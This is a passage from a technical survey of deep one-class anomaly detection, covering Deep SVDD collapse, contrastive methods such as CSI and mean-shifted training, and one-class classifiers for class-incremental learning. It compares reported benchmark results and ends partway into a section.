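With radii of 8 and 12, an embedding at distance 10 scores −4, one at 13 scores 5, and one at the centre scores 96. An anomaly at the centre therefore gets a very high score instead of the lowest possible one. However, the builder has to set two radii, and the detector will flag some normal inputs for being too close to the centre. It will also miss anomalies that fall in gaps within the shell.

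Xiao and colleagues address such gaps by choosing a target distribution for the embeddings in advance, such as points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere. They train the network to match the target by comparing batches of embeddings with random samples from it. The sphere's surface worked best in most of their tests. On its own, this loss could let the network scatter inputs over the target without preserving any information about them, so the method also needs a decoder and a weight to balance the decoder's loss against the matching loss.

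### How to recognise each failure

Comparing the scores of normal and unfamiliar inputs distinguishes a good detector from a collapsed one, whereas a falling loss or a small distance between embeddings can occur in both. For example, if the one-weight network has a bias, with w = 0.1 and b = 0.8, the score of an input at 6 falls from 4 to 0.16, and the score of the normal input at 1.8 falls from 0.01 to 0.0004. The first score is still 400 times the second, so the detector works as well as it did before.

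Most of the following checks require only held-out normal data and some obviously unrelated inputs, such as random noise or images from another dataset.

| Check | Sign of collapse | Sign of empty space |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of unrelated inputs, compared with normal ones | The ratio falls towards 1 during training | Some unrelated inputs score lower than nearly all normal ones |
| Embeddings of different inputs | Nearly identical, whatever the input | Clearly different, but clustered, or much more spread out in some directions |
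| Distance from a low-scoring input to the nearest training embedding | Tiny for every input | Large compared with the usual distance between neighbouring training embeddings |
| AUROC on known anomalies, if there are any | Rises early in training, then falls towards 50% | Well below 50% for some kinds of anomaly |

An AUROC near 50% doesn't prove collapse. The network may have kept its embeddings varied but learned features that don't separate the anomalies, as may have happened with the CIFAR-10 birds. Penalties and decoders are unlikely to help much in that case, and the builder needs a better way to learn features.

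### Uses beyond images

Deep SVDD doesn't depend on the type of input, which is one reason people still use it even though other methods now work better on images. For example, *One-Class Intrusion Detection with Dynamic Graphs* (2025) applies it to computer networks whose connections change over time. *Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection* (2026) applies it to radar signals and uses a second training set to set the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate.

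In *Human Texts Are Outliers*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) use Deep SVDD to detect machine-written text. They treat machine-written text as normal and human writing as the anomaly, because people write in too many styles for any training set to cover. On a collection with text from 27 language models, their detector had an AUROC of 98.3% and an FPR95 of 8.9%. The best earlier method they tested, DeTeCtive, had 95.6% and 16.1%. On topics absent from the training data, the AUROC gap was much larger, at 97.9% against 76.5%.

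Zeng and colleagues also train the detector with a contrastive loss that pushes human text away from machine text, so it isn't purely one-class. This loss penalizes collapse, which matters because standard language encoders have bias terms. But the results can't be credited to Deep SVDD alone. Some of the comparisons are also uncertain because the paper gives two AUROCs, 60.3% and 78.3%, for the same earlier method on the same data.

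If a detector treats machine text as the normal class, text from a new language model may look unfamiliar and be misclassified as human-written. The FPR95 rose to 25.8% for models absent from the training data.

Deep SVDD's results on tabular data are less encouraging. Yang, Huang and colleagues tested it on three small datasets, where its average AUROCs were 67.0% for network traffic, 83.9% for fetal heart monitoring and 64.5% for breast cancer. A one-class support vector machine got 86.3%, 89.8% and 91.3%. These datasets have between 569 and 2,126 rows, so a kernel method needs little computation, and their features already describe the data well. For data like this, the one-class support vector machine is the better starting point.

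*Neural quantum support vector data description for one-class classification* (Im, Oh and Park, 2026) tested a version of Deep SVDD on card transactions and network intrusions, with the last layers replaced by a simulated quantum circuit. This version usually beat ordinary Deep SVDD with fewer parameters. Im, Oh and Park set the radius to the distance from the center to the farthest training example. This is risky with real transactions because one undetected fraud in the training data could enlarge the sphere enough to let others through.

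## Learning features for one normal class by contrastive training

A network can minimise the Deep SVDD loss without learning much about the images. Contrastive learning sets a harder task: the network has to match two altered copies of the same image and tell them apart from copies of other images. This needs no labels, so it works with a single normal class. (The classifier-contrastive loss, which trains a new one-class classifier to outscore older ones on its own class, uses the word differently, because it compares classifiers and not images.)

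### The contrastive loss

The usual starting point is SimCLR, which Ting Chen and colleagues published in 2020. Each training step takes a batch of B images and makes two altered copies of each by cropping it at random, changing its colours, and sometimes flipping it or turning it grey. For each of the 2B copies, the other copy of the same image is the positive, and the remaining 2B − 2 copies are the negatives.

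The loss compares copies by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. It is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If a copy has similarity $s_+$ to its positive and $s_j$ to each negative j, its loss is

$$\ell = -\ln\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ determines how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. Suppose τ is 0.5, the positive has a similarity of 0.9, and the only negative has a similarity of 0.1. The two exponentials are 6.05 and 1.22, so the fraction is 0.832 and the loss is 0.184.

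In a collapsed network, all similarities are 1, so with one negative the fraction is one half and the loss is 0.693. Contrastive training therefore penalises collapse, whereas the Deep SVDD loss rewards it.

### Why the loss spreads out the normal class

When all the training images are normal, the negatives are normal too, so the loss pushes normal images away from each other. In the example, moving the negative from a similarity of 0.1 to −0.9 reduces the loss from 0.184 to 0.027. Making the two copies of the same image match perfectly would instead reduce it only to 0.153.

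Perera and colleagues say that features for one-class classification should give images of the same class similar embeddings and images of different classes distinct ones. The contrastive loss works against similarity within a class. With a very large number of negatives, the loss is lowest when the embeddings cover all directions evenly. Every anomaly then has normal images close by, so no distance or density score can distinguish it from them.

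Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification*, tested this by training on single CIFAR-10 classes with batches of 8 to 512 images. Larger batches, which contain more negatives, spread the network's outputs more evenly, until a detector that used those outputs did only slightly better than guessing. Batches of 32 worked best, and with fewer than 16 images the network didn't learn useful features.

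Detection also depends on which layer supplies the features. SimCLR adds a small network called the projection head after the embedding and applies the loss to the head's outputs. Sohn and colleagues got better detection from the embedding than from the head's outputs, and a deeper head improved detection further.

### CSI: rotated images as negatives

*CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020), short for "contrasting shifted instances", adds rotated images as negatives to stand in for anomalies. It rotates every training image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treats the four versions as different images. Two altered copies of an upright horse are still a positive pair, but an upright horse and the same horse on its side are now a negative pair. CSI also trains a small classifier to recognise which of the four rotations an image has.

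The basic CSI score uses the output z(x) of the projection head:

$$s_{\text{con}}(x)=\max_m \operatorname{sim}\big(z(x),z(x_m)\big)\cdot\lVert z(x)\rVert$$

The first factor is the cosine similarity to the nearest training image $x_m$, and the second is the length of the output vector. Both tend to be higher for familiar images, so their product is a confidence score.

The full score adds up results for all four rotations S:

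$$s_{\text{CSI}}(x)=\sum_{S}\Big[\lambda_S\,s_{\text{con}}(S(x))+\lambda'_S\,g_S(S(x))\Big]$$

In the first term, CSI compares the rotated test image with training images that have the same rotation. In the second term, $g_S$ is the rotation classifier's logit for the correct rotation. The weights λ and λ′ divide each term by its average over the training images, so that no rotation dominates the sum.

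The length is useful even though the loss depends only on angles. Tack and colleagues suspect that lengthening the outputs is an easy way for the network to make two copies of an image more similar, because the same difference between two vectors makes a smaller angle when the vectors are longer. On CIFAR-10, length alone gave an AUROC of 92.7%, similarity alone 90.1% and the two together 93.3%.

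IsoMax+ makes the opposite choice and discards the length of the embedding. In *Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection*, Reiss and Hoshen (2021) also found that length did not help with features from an ImageNet classifier. Whether length is informative therefore depends on how the network was trained.

### What makes CSI work

On the one-class CIFAR-10 test, CSI had an average AUROC of 94.3%, compared with 87.9% for SimCLR and 90.1% for the best earlier method, which predicts rotations and shifts. When Tack and colleagues trained networks with each part of the loss separately, rotated negatives gave 91.6% and the rotation classifier gave 88.6%, so the two parts work better together.

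About half of the improvement over SimCLR comes from the training and half from the score. With the fully trained CSI network, the basic score on a single copy of each test image reached an AUROC of 91.3%. Gaining the remaining 3 points takes more computation, because the full score averages over many altered copies of the test image. The AUROC was 92.2% with 4 copies and 94.3% with 40. Memory is less of a problem, since keeping representatives for only 1% of the training images lowered the AUROC by 0.1 points.

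Tack and colleagues also tried other alterations in place of rotation. They first measured how well plain SimCLR could tell the altered images from the originals. They then used each alteration in two ways, either pulling the altered copies toward the originals or pushing them away. The table gives AUROCs in percent, and the baseline for the last two columns is SimCLR's 87.9%.

| Alteration | Altered images against originals | Pulled together | Pushed apart |
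|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2 | 76.5 | 94.3 |
| Shuffled parts | 83.8 | 73.1 | 90.7 |
| Masked patch | 79.5 | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| Blur | 76.0 | 88.0 | 89.2 |
| Noise | 74.4 | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| Edge filter | 69.2 | 85.0 | 88.3 |

The first column is useful because a builder can calculate it without any anomalies. It correctly identifies the best two alterations but doesn't rank the others reliably. For example, masking a patch comes third in the first column and fifth in the last.

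The average over classes hides CSI's poor results on some pairs. With cats as the normal class, its AUROC against dogs was only 67.0%, and with deer as the normal class, its AUROC against horses was 69.0%. Results for a pair also depend on which class is normal. A detector trained on trucks got 72.3% against cars, while one trained on cars got 95.0% against trucks.

Tack and colleagues also found that two common test sets, small versions of LSUN and ImageNet, contained visible noise from faulty resizing. A score that only measures how smooth an image is, with no neural network, separated the faulty LSUN images from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 95.7%. On correctly resized images, its AUROC was 44.1%, and CSI's fell from 97.5% to 90.3%. Published results on these datasets are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version the researchers used.

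### Learning features first and fitting a detector afterwards

Sohn and colleagues developed a similar training method, called distribution augmentation, at about the same time. It also treats rotated images as separate images that the network must tell apart. But they justify this differently, arguing that the upright images have to share the sphere of possible directions with three rotated sets, so they can no longer spread over all of it and end up in a more compact region.

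Their results partly support this explanation. They trained networks with and without distribution augmentation and with five batch sizes, and found a correlation of 0.91 between how uneven the outputs were and how well they worked for detection. Since the comparison mixes two training methods, some of this correlation may come from other differences between them. Better evidence is that treating mirrored images as separate images raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 90.7%, from 89.0% for plain contrastive training, even though a mirrored horse is still a normal horse and so a poor stand-in for an anomaly.

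The second stage discards the projection head and fits a standard detector to the embeddings of the normal images. Sohn and colleagues tried a one-class support vector machine and kernel density estimation, which scores an input by

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\sum_{m} e^{-\gamma\lVert f(x)-f(x_m)\rVert^2}$$

Here f(x) is the embedding scaled to length 1, and γ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. An input gets a high score if many training images are close to it.

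With rotations, the support vector machine reached 92.5% and density estimation 92.4%. Adding mirror images raised this to 93.7%, and combining 25 networks raised it to 94.6%, about the same as CSI. A single Gaussian distribution fitted to the embeddings reached 92.0%. It scores new images much faster than the other two because it doesn't compare them with stored ones. It was also less affected when the training data contained many anomalies.

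Separating feature learning from anomaly scoring can help even when the features don't come from contrastive training. Sohn and colleagues took a network trained to predict rotations and scored images in two ways, by its rotation predictions and by density estimation on its embeddings. On CIFAR-10, density estimation raised the AUROC from 86.8% to 89.3%. In a test that treated faces without glasses as normal and faces with glasses as anomalies, it raised the AUROC from 51.4% to 77.4%. The embeddings contained information about glasses that the rotation predictions hardly reflected.

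### Starting from pretrained features

CSI and distribution augmentation train a network from scratch on a few thousand normal images. Reiss and Hoshen start with a network already trained to classify ImageNet. Its embeddings of one class, such as aeroplanes, already lie close together. Further training with the ordinary contrastive loss quickly made detection worse, because the fastest way to reduce the loss was to spread the aeroplanes over the whole sphere, which destroyed the useful structure.

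Their solution is to measure angles from the centre of the normal data instead of from the origin. They scale each embedding to length 1 and subtract c, the average of the scaled training embeddings before this further training. The contrastive loss stays the same, except that the similarity of two images x and x′ becomes

$$\operatorname{sim}\left(\frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}-c,\;\frac{f(x')}{\lVert f(x')\rVert}-c\right)$$

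Suppose two normal images have embeddings 5 degrees to either side of the average direction. Measured from the origin, the embeddings are 10 degrees apart and have a similarity of 0.985, so the ordinary loss pushes them apart strongly. If we measure from their average instead, they lie in exactly opposite directions and have a similarity of −1. Pushing them further apart then can't reduce the loss, so training can concentrate on matching copies of the same image.

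The anomaly score is the sum of 1 minus the cosine similarity between the input and each of its two nearest training images, with angles measured from the origin. On CIFAR-10, this mean-shifted contrastive training reached 97.2% with a 152-layer ResNet and 98.6% with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of small patches.

The same nearest-neighbour method reached 95.8% with the original ResNet features, so mean-shifted training added only 1.4 points. The choice of pretrained network and detector can make a bigger difference. Sohn and colleagues got only 80.0% using features from a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, with a support vector machine or density estimation as the detector.

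Pretraining helps most when normal images are scarce. With 200 training images from one CIFAR-10 class, CSI scored 81.3% and mean-shifted training scored 96.5%. On aerial photographs, which look quite different from ImageNet images, CSI scored 78.5% and mean-shifted training scored 97.7%.

Mean-shifted training doesn't improve on the ordinary contrastive loss when the network starts from random weights, because the centre is then meaningless. It also collapses if training continues too long, though more slowly than the same network does with the Deep SVDD loss. Reiss and Hoshen stopped after 25 epochs.

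Starting CSI from features pretrained on ImageNet lowered its AUROC from 94.3% to 89.5%. Reiss and Hoshen argue that this happens because a pretrained network can recognise the rotation of almost any object, including anomalies, so the rotation classifier no longer separates anomalies from normal images.

### Recent results on the same test

*GeneralAD* (Sträter, Salehi and colleagues, 2024) reaches 99.3% on one-class CIFAR-10 without CLIP or contrastive training of its own. It uses features from a large version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a large image collection without labels. It adds random noise to the features of normal images and trains a small network to tell the noisy features from the clean ones. In a comparison of models of the same size, the method reached 99.1% with DINOv2 and 93.0% with an older vision transformer, so much of the progress comes from better pretrained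 features.

*Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks* (Park, Seo and Kim, 2025) also reached 99.3%. The method trains two networks to imitate DINOv2 on normal images and flags images on which they imitate it poorly. In the paper's comparison, a simple nearest-neighbour detector reached 97.7%. Nearest neighbours on strong pretrained features is therefore the first method to try on ordinary photographs, and extra training is justified only if it does better.

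The detectors differ more on a harder version of the test, in which half of the CIFAR-10 classes are normal and the other half are anomalies. Park and colleagues' method got 97.8%, nearest neighbours 92.1% and mean-shifted training 89.7%. The pretrained networks have probably seen many pictures of cars, dogs and ships, so high scores on CIFAR-10 are weaker evidence for detecting objects that the pretraining data didn't contain. Sohn and colleagues attribute the success of ImageNet features on some datasets to the similarity between those datasets' classes and ImageNet's.

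Anomalies that differ only slightly from normal images are harder still to detect. Sträter and colleagues list 97.2% for mean-shifted training on CIFAR-10, but 79.8% for telling similar types of aircraft apart and 85.5% on MVTec, a collection of photographs of industrial products with and without defects. Their own method got 94.6% on the aircraft and 99.2% on MVTec. For MVTec, however, they added noise to random parts of the image instead of the whole image, so they had to know what kind of anomaly to expect.

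### When the alterations are wrong for the data

The alterations determine which differences the network learns to notice and which it learns to ignore. Both kinds can cause trouble.

Rotation is a bad choice of negative when it hardly changes the image. A piece of cloth looks much the same on its side, so CSI would train the network to separate nearly identical images. Steel surfaces and aerial photographs have no natural upright position either. Tack and colleagues tested CSI with photographs of textures as normal data and textiles as anomalies. It detected anomalies less well than plain SimCLR when the negatives were rotated images, but better when they were images with added noise.

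Sohn and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 with every image rotated at random, so that no orientation was more normal than another. A network trained to predict rotations fell to 60.7%, but distribution augmentation still reached 92.4%. This is consistent with the texture results, because a photograph of a dog still looks different after another quarter turn, and a network can learn to tell the two versions apart even if neither is upright. Distribution augmentation therefore depends on whether the alteration visibly changes a single image, not on whether the dataset has a usual orientation.

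The alterations used to create positive pairs can also hide anomalies. SimCLR changes the colours of an image and pulls the copies together, which trains the network to ignore colour. If a faulty pill differs from a normal one only in being yellow instead of white, their embeddings may be nearly the same. Likewise, a network trained to match crops of the same object may fail to detect that part of the object is missing.

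Leaving out these alterations makes detection worse, because they also prevent the network from matching copies by superficial features such as overall colour. Without colour changes, SimCLR's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.9% to 78.8%, and without cropping it fell to 55.7%. Someone who expects anomalies of colour could instead treat colour-changed copies as negatives. When Tack and colleagues did this with copies converted to grey, the AUROC was 88.3%, slightly better than plain SimCLR.

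Even suitable alterations may not be enough to detect subtle anomalies. *Pediatric Otoscopy Video Screening with Shift Contrastive Anomaly Detection* (2021) applied mean-shifted training to videos of children's ears. Healthy and diseased ears look so similar that their embeddings remained close together after training. CSI had the same difficulty with the industrial defects in MVTec, where Reiss and Hoshen measured its AUROC at 63.6%. Sohn and colleagues got 86.5% by training on small patches of each image, because a scratch takes up more of a patch than of the whole image.

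### The cost of having no class labels

Normal data with several labelled classes allows two kinds of contrastive training. Instance-level training, as in SimCLR, pulls together only copies of the same image. Supervised contrastive training pulls together all images of the same class and pushes different classes apart.

Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, compared both with an ordinary classifier. They trained the same type of network in all three ways and used two scores: kernel density estimation, which ignores class labels, and the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, which uses them. The table shows some of the AUROCs in percent.

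| Trained on | OOD images | Score | Ordinary classifier | Instance-level | Supervised contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Density | 95.0 | 57.4 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Mahalanobis | 89.1 | 90.8 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Density | 88.3 | 57.6 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 87.5 | 78.4 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST | Mahalanobis | 65.6 | 39.8 | 62.5 |

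Keshtmand and colleagues conclude that instance-level training works well when the unfamiliar images are very different from the training data, such as house numbers among photographs of objects, and badly when they are similar. The Mahalanobis results for CIFAR-10 fit this conclusion. The last row doesn't, because the detector did worse than guessing even though handwritten digits are very different from the photographs in CIFAR-100.

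The poor density results may also come from the choice of layer, which is a simpler explanation than the lack of labels. Keshtmand and colleagues used a queue of 4,096 stored outputs as negatives for each copy, then applied density estimation to the same outputs that the loss had spread out. Sohn and colleagues had found that such outputs become nearly useless with many negatives, and that the layer before them works better.

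Training without labels can also work when the images to be detected are similar to the training data. CSI, trained on all of CIFAR-10 without labels, distinguished CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 89.2%, while Tack and colleagues' ordinary classifier, trained with labels, got 85.8%. It isn't clear which part of CSI explains why it did better than the 78.4% in the table, since the network, training time and detection score all differ.

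A supervised version of CSI did better on the same test, reaching 90.5%, or 92.2% when it averaged its predictions over the four rotations. It also raised classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.0% to 94.8%, or 96.1% with averaging. Some systems that learn new classes in sequence also use CSI.

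## Adding a one-class classifier for each new class

Many classifiers need new classes after they are already in use, as when a shop adds products or a survey finds a plant species absent from the training data. In class-incremental learning, the classes arrive in groups called tasks. The network trains on one task at a time, and after each one it has to classify images from all the classes so far, without being told which task an image belongs to. Retraining on everything would be simplest, but the old images may no longer be available. *Continual Learning by Using Information of Each Class Holistically* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2021) mentions old data that was never recorded, that someone else owns, or that privacy rules keep from being shared.

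### Why a softmax classifier forgets

Suppose a softmax classifier has learned aeroplanes and cars, and now trains only on birds and cats. For each training image, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of class i is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}=p_i-y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. "Aeroplane" is never correct in the new data, so its slope is always positive, and gradient descent keeps pushing its logit down. There are no aeroplane images to push it back up. Training also changes the earlier layers, which can lose the features that separated aeroplanes from cars. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

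Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, measured how severe forgetting is. They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and trained an ordinary network on one task after another, which left it with a final accuracy of 19.62%. The last task supplies 20% of the test images, so the network had learned that task and got almost everything else wrong.

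The damage extended beyond the final layer. When Buzzega and colleagues gave the network each image's task, it had to choose between only two classes, but it still got 61.02% right. A network trained on all the tasks together got 98.31%.

One family of remedies penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Two such methods, online elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence, reached 19.49% and 19.48%, no better than doing nothing. Experience replay, which stores a few old images and mixes them into later training, works much better. It reached 44.79% with 200 stored images.

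Another remedy is to train a separate network for each task and never change it afterwards. Progressive neural networks do this and reached 95.13% when given the task each input belongs to. They can't be used without that information because nothing else indicates which network's output to trust.

### One frozen network per class

A one-class classifier scores how well an input fits its class, so these scores can be used to choose between separate networks. In *ILCOC*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train a separate Deep SVDD network for each class and freeze it when its task ends, so learning a new class can't overwrite what the earlier networks learned.

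In the basic version, which Sun and colleagues call ILPOC, the network $f_i$ for class i learns to place that class's embeddings close to a centre $c_i$. Its score for an input x is the reciprocal of the squared distance:

$$s_i(x)=\frac{1}{\lVert f_i(x)-c_i\rVert^2+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The system runs x through every network and chooses the class with the highest score. Since the reciprocal falls as the distance rises, this is the class with the smallest distance.

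This rule works only if the networks measure distance on similar scales. Suppose a photograph of a cat has a squared distance of 0.09 in the cat network and 0.30 in the dog network. The scores are 11.1 and 3.3, so the system correctly classifies the photograph as a cat. If longer training had made all the dog network's squared distances five times smaller, the photograph's squared distance in that network would be 0.06 and its score would be 16.7, so the system would classify it as a dog.

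The dog network is as good a detector as before, because it still ranks all inputs in the same order and so has the same AUROC. If dogs had squared distances of about 0.10 before, they now have about 0.02, still well below the cat's 0.06. A one-class classifier therefore needs two properties in this setting. Discriminability means that a classifier gives its own class higher scores than other inputs. Comparability means that scores from different classifiers can be ranked against each other for the same input. In the example, both networks discriminate perfectly between cats and dogs, but their scores aren't comparable.

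Deep SVDD does little to keep distance scales similar across classifiers. Its loss keeps falling as distances shrink, and how far they shrink can depend on the variety of images in the class, the starting weights and the length of training.

### The three ILCOC losses

ILCOC, the full method, replaces the Deep SVDD loss with three others. Write $d_i(x)$ for the squared distance $\lVert f_i(x)-c_i\rVert^2$.

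The **scale-boundary loss** is the average over images of class i of

$$\max\{0,\;d_i(x)-r^2\}$$

This is the penalty from soft-boundary Deep SVDD, but with a fixed radius that all the classifiers share. Sun and colleagues set r² to 0.1. An image at a squared distance of 0.30 adds 0.20 to the loss, while one at 0.09 adds nothing, so the loss doesn't pull it any closer. But the radius is only an upper limit. The dog network that places dogs at 0.02 also has a loss of zero, so this loss alone wouldn't correct the error with the cat.

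The **classifier-contrastive loss** runs the same images through the frozen networks of older classes and compares the distances. For each image of class i, it is the average over all older classes j of

$$\max\{0,\;d_i(x)-d_j(x)\}$$

If the older dog network gives the cat photograph a distance of 0.06 and the cat network gives it 0.09, the difference of 0.03 counts as a loss. Training then lowers the cat network's distance until it is no greater than 0.06. The loss has no margin, so it is zero when the two distances are equal. It is also averaged over the older classes, which dilutes single errors. If only one of 199 older networks gives a photograph a smaller distance than the new network does, that photograph contributes 1/199 of the difference.

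The **negative-suppression loss** is the average of the score $1/(d_i(x)+\varepsilon)$ over images of the other classes in the same task, so minimising it pushes those images away from the centre of class i. Because the score is a reciprocal, the closest images affect the loss most. Increasing $d_i(x)$ from 0.06 to 0.12 reduces an image's score by 8.3, whereas increasing it from 0.30 to 0.36 reduces the score by only 0.6.

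The total loss is a weighted sum. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues weighted the classifier-contrastive loss by 1 and negative suppression by 0.8. On Tiny-ImageNet, they used 0.5 and 0.04.

| Loss | Images it uses | Networks it uses | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-boundary | The new class | The new one | Brings the new class inside a shared radius |
| Classifier-contrastive | The new class | The new one and all older ones | Makes the new classifier outscore older ones on its own class |
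| Negative-suppression | Other classes in the same task | The new one | Lowers the new classifier's scores on those classes |

None of these losses lowers a new classifier's score on images from earlier tasks. If dogs arrive after cats, the dog network never trains on cat images, and the cat network is frozen, so the cat photograph that the dog network places at 0.06 stays misclassified. The classifier-contrastive loss would have fixed this error if dogs had arrived first.

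With ten classes, there are 90 ways to mistake one class for another. If the classes arrive in pairs, 10 of these mistakes are between classes of the same task, where negative suppression helps. The classifier-contrastive loss applies to another 40, in which the model assigns an image of a newer class to an older one. No loss applies to the remaining 40, in which the model assigns an image of an older class to a newer one.

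The classifier-contrastive loss may even make these 40 mistakes more likely. A network can satisfy it by shrinking all its distances, which raises its scores on every input, including images of old classes.

The problem also occurs in methods without one-class classifiers. *CIFNet* (2025) adds output neurons for new classes to a classifier while protecting the weights of the old ones. The new neurons can respond strongly to old classes because they were trained only on the current task. *CIFNet* distinguishes this from forgetting because the old neurons still work as before. It corrects the problem with a calibration buffer that exposes the new neurons to embeddings of old classes.

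### How well ILCOC worked

Sun and colleagues split MNIST and CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each, and Tiny-ImageNet into ten tasks of 20 classes each. They used a small fully connected network for MNIST and a ResNet-18 for the other two datasets, without pretrained features. They took the results for other methods from Buzzega and colleagues, but left out some of the stronger methods. The table adds two of these.

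| Method | Stored images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on each task in turn | 0 | 19.60 | 19.62 | 7.92 |
| Online elastic weight consolidation | 0 | 20.46 | 19.49 | 7.58 |
| Learning without forgetting | 0 | 19.62 | 19.61 | 8.46 |
| ILCOC | 0 | 74.51 | 38.40 | 16.97 |
| Function distance regularisation (FDR) | 200 | 79.43 | 30.91 | 8.70 |
| Experience replay | 200 | – | 44.79 | 8.49 |
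| DER++ | 200 | – | 64.88 | 10.96 |
| Training on all tasks together | All | 95.57 | 92.20 | 59.99 |

ILCOC performs far better than the other methods that store no images. FDR, which keeps a network's outputs on stored images close to their earlier values, beats ILCOC on MNIST but not on the other two datasets. But on CIFAR-10, ILCOC does worse than experience replay and much worse than DER++, which replays stored images with both their labels and the network's earlier outputs for them.

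ILCOC compares best with the other methods on Tiny-ImageNet, where 200 stored images amount to one per class. DER++ overtakes ILCOC there when it has 500 stored images, reaching 19.38%.

Sun and colleagues give 95.99% for joint training on Tiny-ImageNet, but Buzzega and colleagues' table has 59.99%, so Sun and colleagues probably swapped the first two digits. With the corrected figure, ILCOC is 43 points below joint training on this dataset, not 79.

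Much simpler methods do about as well on the easier datasets. In *Prediction Error-based Classification for Class-Incremental Learning*, Zając, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) tested one that stores only an average for each class and chooses the nearest. It got 82.03% on MNIST and 27.70% on CIFAR-10. Adding a covariance matrix shared by all the classes raised these to 88.01% and 41.37%. The CIFAR-10 result is slightly better than that of ILCOC, which uses ten deep networks.

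Sun and colleagues also removed the losses one at a time on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell when they removed either the classifier-contrastive loss or negative suppression. Setting the radius to zero, which turns the scale-boundary loss back into the Deep SVDD loss, improved accuracy on the first task. For later tasks, they support the scale-boundary loss by comparing ILCOC with ILPOC. But ILPOC lacks all three losses, so this comparison can't show how much the scale-boundary loss contributes.

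These tests measured only how well ILCOC chooses among known classes. It always picks the class with the highest score, even if every score is low. One-class classifiers seem well suited to rejecting unknown inputs, since they could flag an input far from every centre. But Sun and colleagues did not test this, so their accuracies don't show whether the method works as an OOD detector.

### Generating images of the old classes

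Computing the missing loss requires images of old classes. In *Exemplar-free Class Incremental Learning via Discriminative and Comparable One-class Classifiers* (2022), the same group generates them with DisCOIL, which replaces each Deep SVDD network with a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder trained so that its embeddings roughly follow a standard normal distribution. Decoding a random embedding drawn from that distribution produces a new image resembling the training data.

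Each autoencoder reconstructs its own class better than others, so its reconstruction error can serve as the anomaly score for that class. The autoencoder also replaces the deleted images.

Let $e_i(x)$ be the reconstruction error of class i's autoencoder. When a new class arrives, comparability requires

$$e_{\text{new}}(x)<e_{\text{old}}(x)\quad\text{and}\quad e_{\text{new}}(\tilde{x})>e_{\text{old}}(\tilde{x})$$

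for each real image x of the new class and each generated image x̃ of an old class. The first inequality does the same work as ILCOC's classifier-contrastive loss, and the second covers the mistakes that ILCOC ignores. If the cat autoencoder reconstructs a generated cat with an error of 0.05 and the new dog autoencoder manages 0.04, training can now make the dog autoencoder worse at cats without changing the frozen one.

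The protection depends on how well the generated images represent the real ones. The dog autoencoder can still reconstruct real cats better than the cat autoencoder does if they look unlike anything the cat autoencoder produces. Zając and colleagues point out that good generative models are hard to train, especially on complex data or with few images. They tested a separate variational autoencoder for each class, without DisCOIL's comparisons between old and new ones, and showed each image only once during training. Accuracy was 83.98% on MNIST but 42.71% on CIFAR-10.

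Better image generators may help. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) trains separate modern generators for successive tasks and classifies an image by how likely it is under each class. This also avoids forgetting, but the experiment covers only ten ImageNet classes in two tasks.

### Making scores comparable without old images

Another solution is to make every classifier's scores follow the same distribution on its own class. *Class Incremental Learning based on Identically Distributed Parallel One-Class Classifiers* trains each network so that its class's embeddings follow a standard normal distribution around the centre. The squared distance from the centre then follows a chi-square distribution, whose shape depends only on its degrees of freedom. If the coordinates are independent, the degrees of freedom equal the number of coordinates,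 so 128 coordinates give a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 16. The method then removes the dependence on the degrees of freedom, so that the scores of all the classes follow one distribution.

This is stricter than ILCOC's shared radius, because it rules out a network that places its whole class at a fifth of the usual distance. The paper reports gains of 1.6% on CIFAR-100 and 2.8% on Tiny-ImageNet over the best earlier method. But the distribution describes only how a network scores its own class, so it doesn't limit how close images of other classes may fall to the centre.

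Zając and colleagues measured comparability directly, using a different kind of one-class classifier. They give a teacher network random weights and never train it. For each class, they train a small student network to copy the teacher's outputs on images of that class. A student copies the teacher much more accurately on images like those it trained on than on others, so the system chooses the class whose student has the smallest error.

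To test whether the errors were comparable, they multiplied each class's error by a constant, chosen to work best on the test images. No real system could do this, but it shows how much poor comparability reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose only from 58.94% to 61.01%, so the original errors were already nearly comparable.

The result depended on every class having the same number of images. When Zając and colleagues doubled the images of one class and halved those of another, accuracy fell from 58.94% to 28.96%. Each student trained once on each of its images, so a class with more images also got more training steps. Giving every class the same number of steps brought accuracy back to 55.84%. On SVHN, where some digits are naturally more common than others, the same change raised accuracy from 21.73% to 68.65%.

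Deep SVDD distances also shrink during training, so the same thing could happen there. One-class classifiers trained separately should get equal numbers of training steps, which takes no extra effort and requires no old data.

### Small classifiers on shared features

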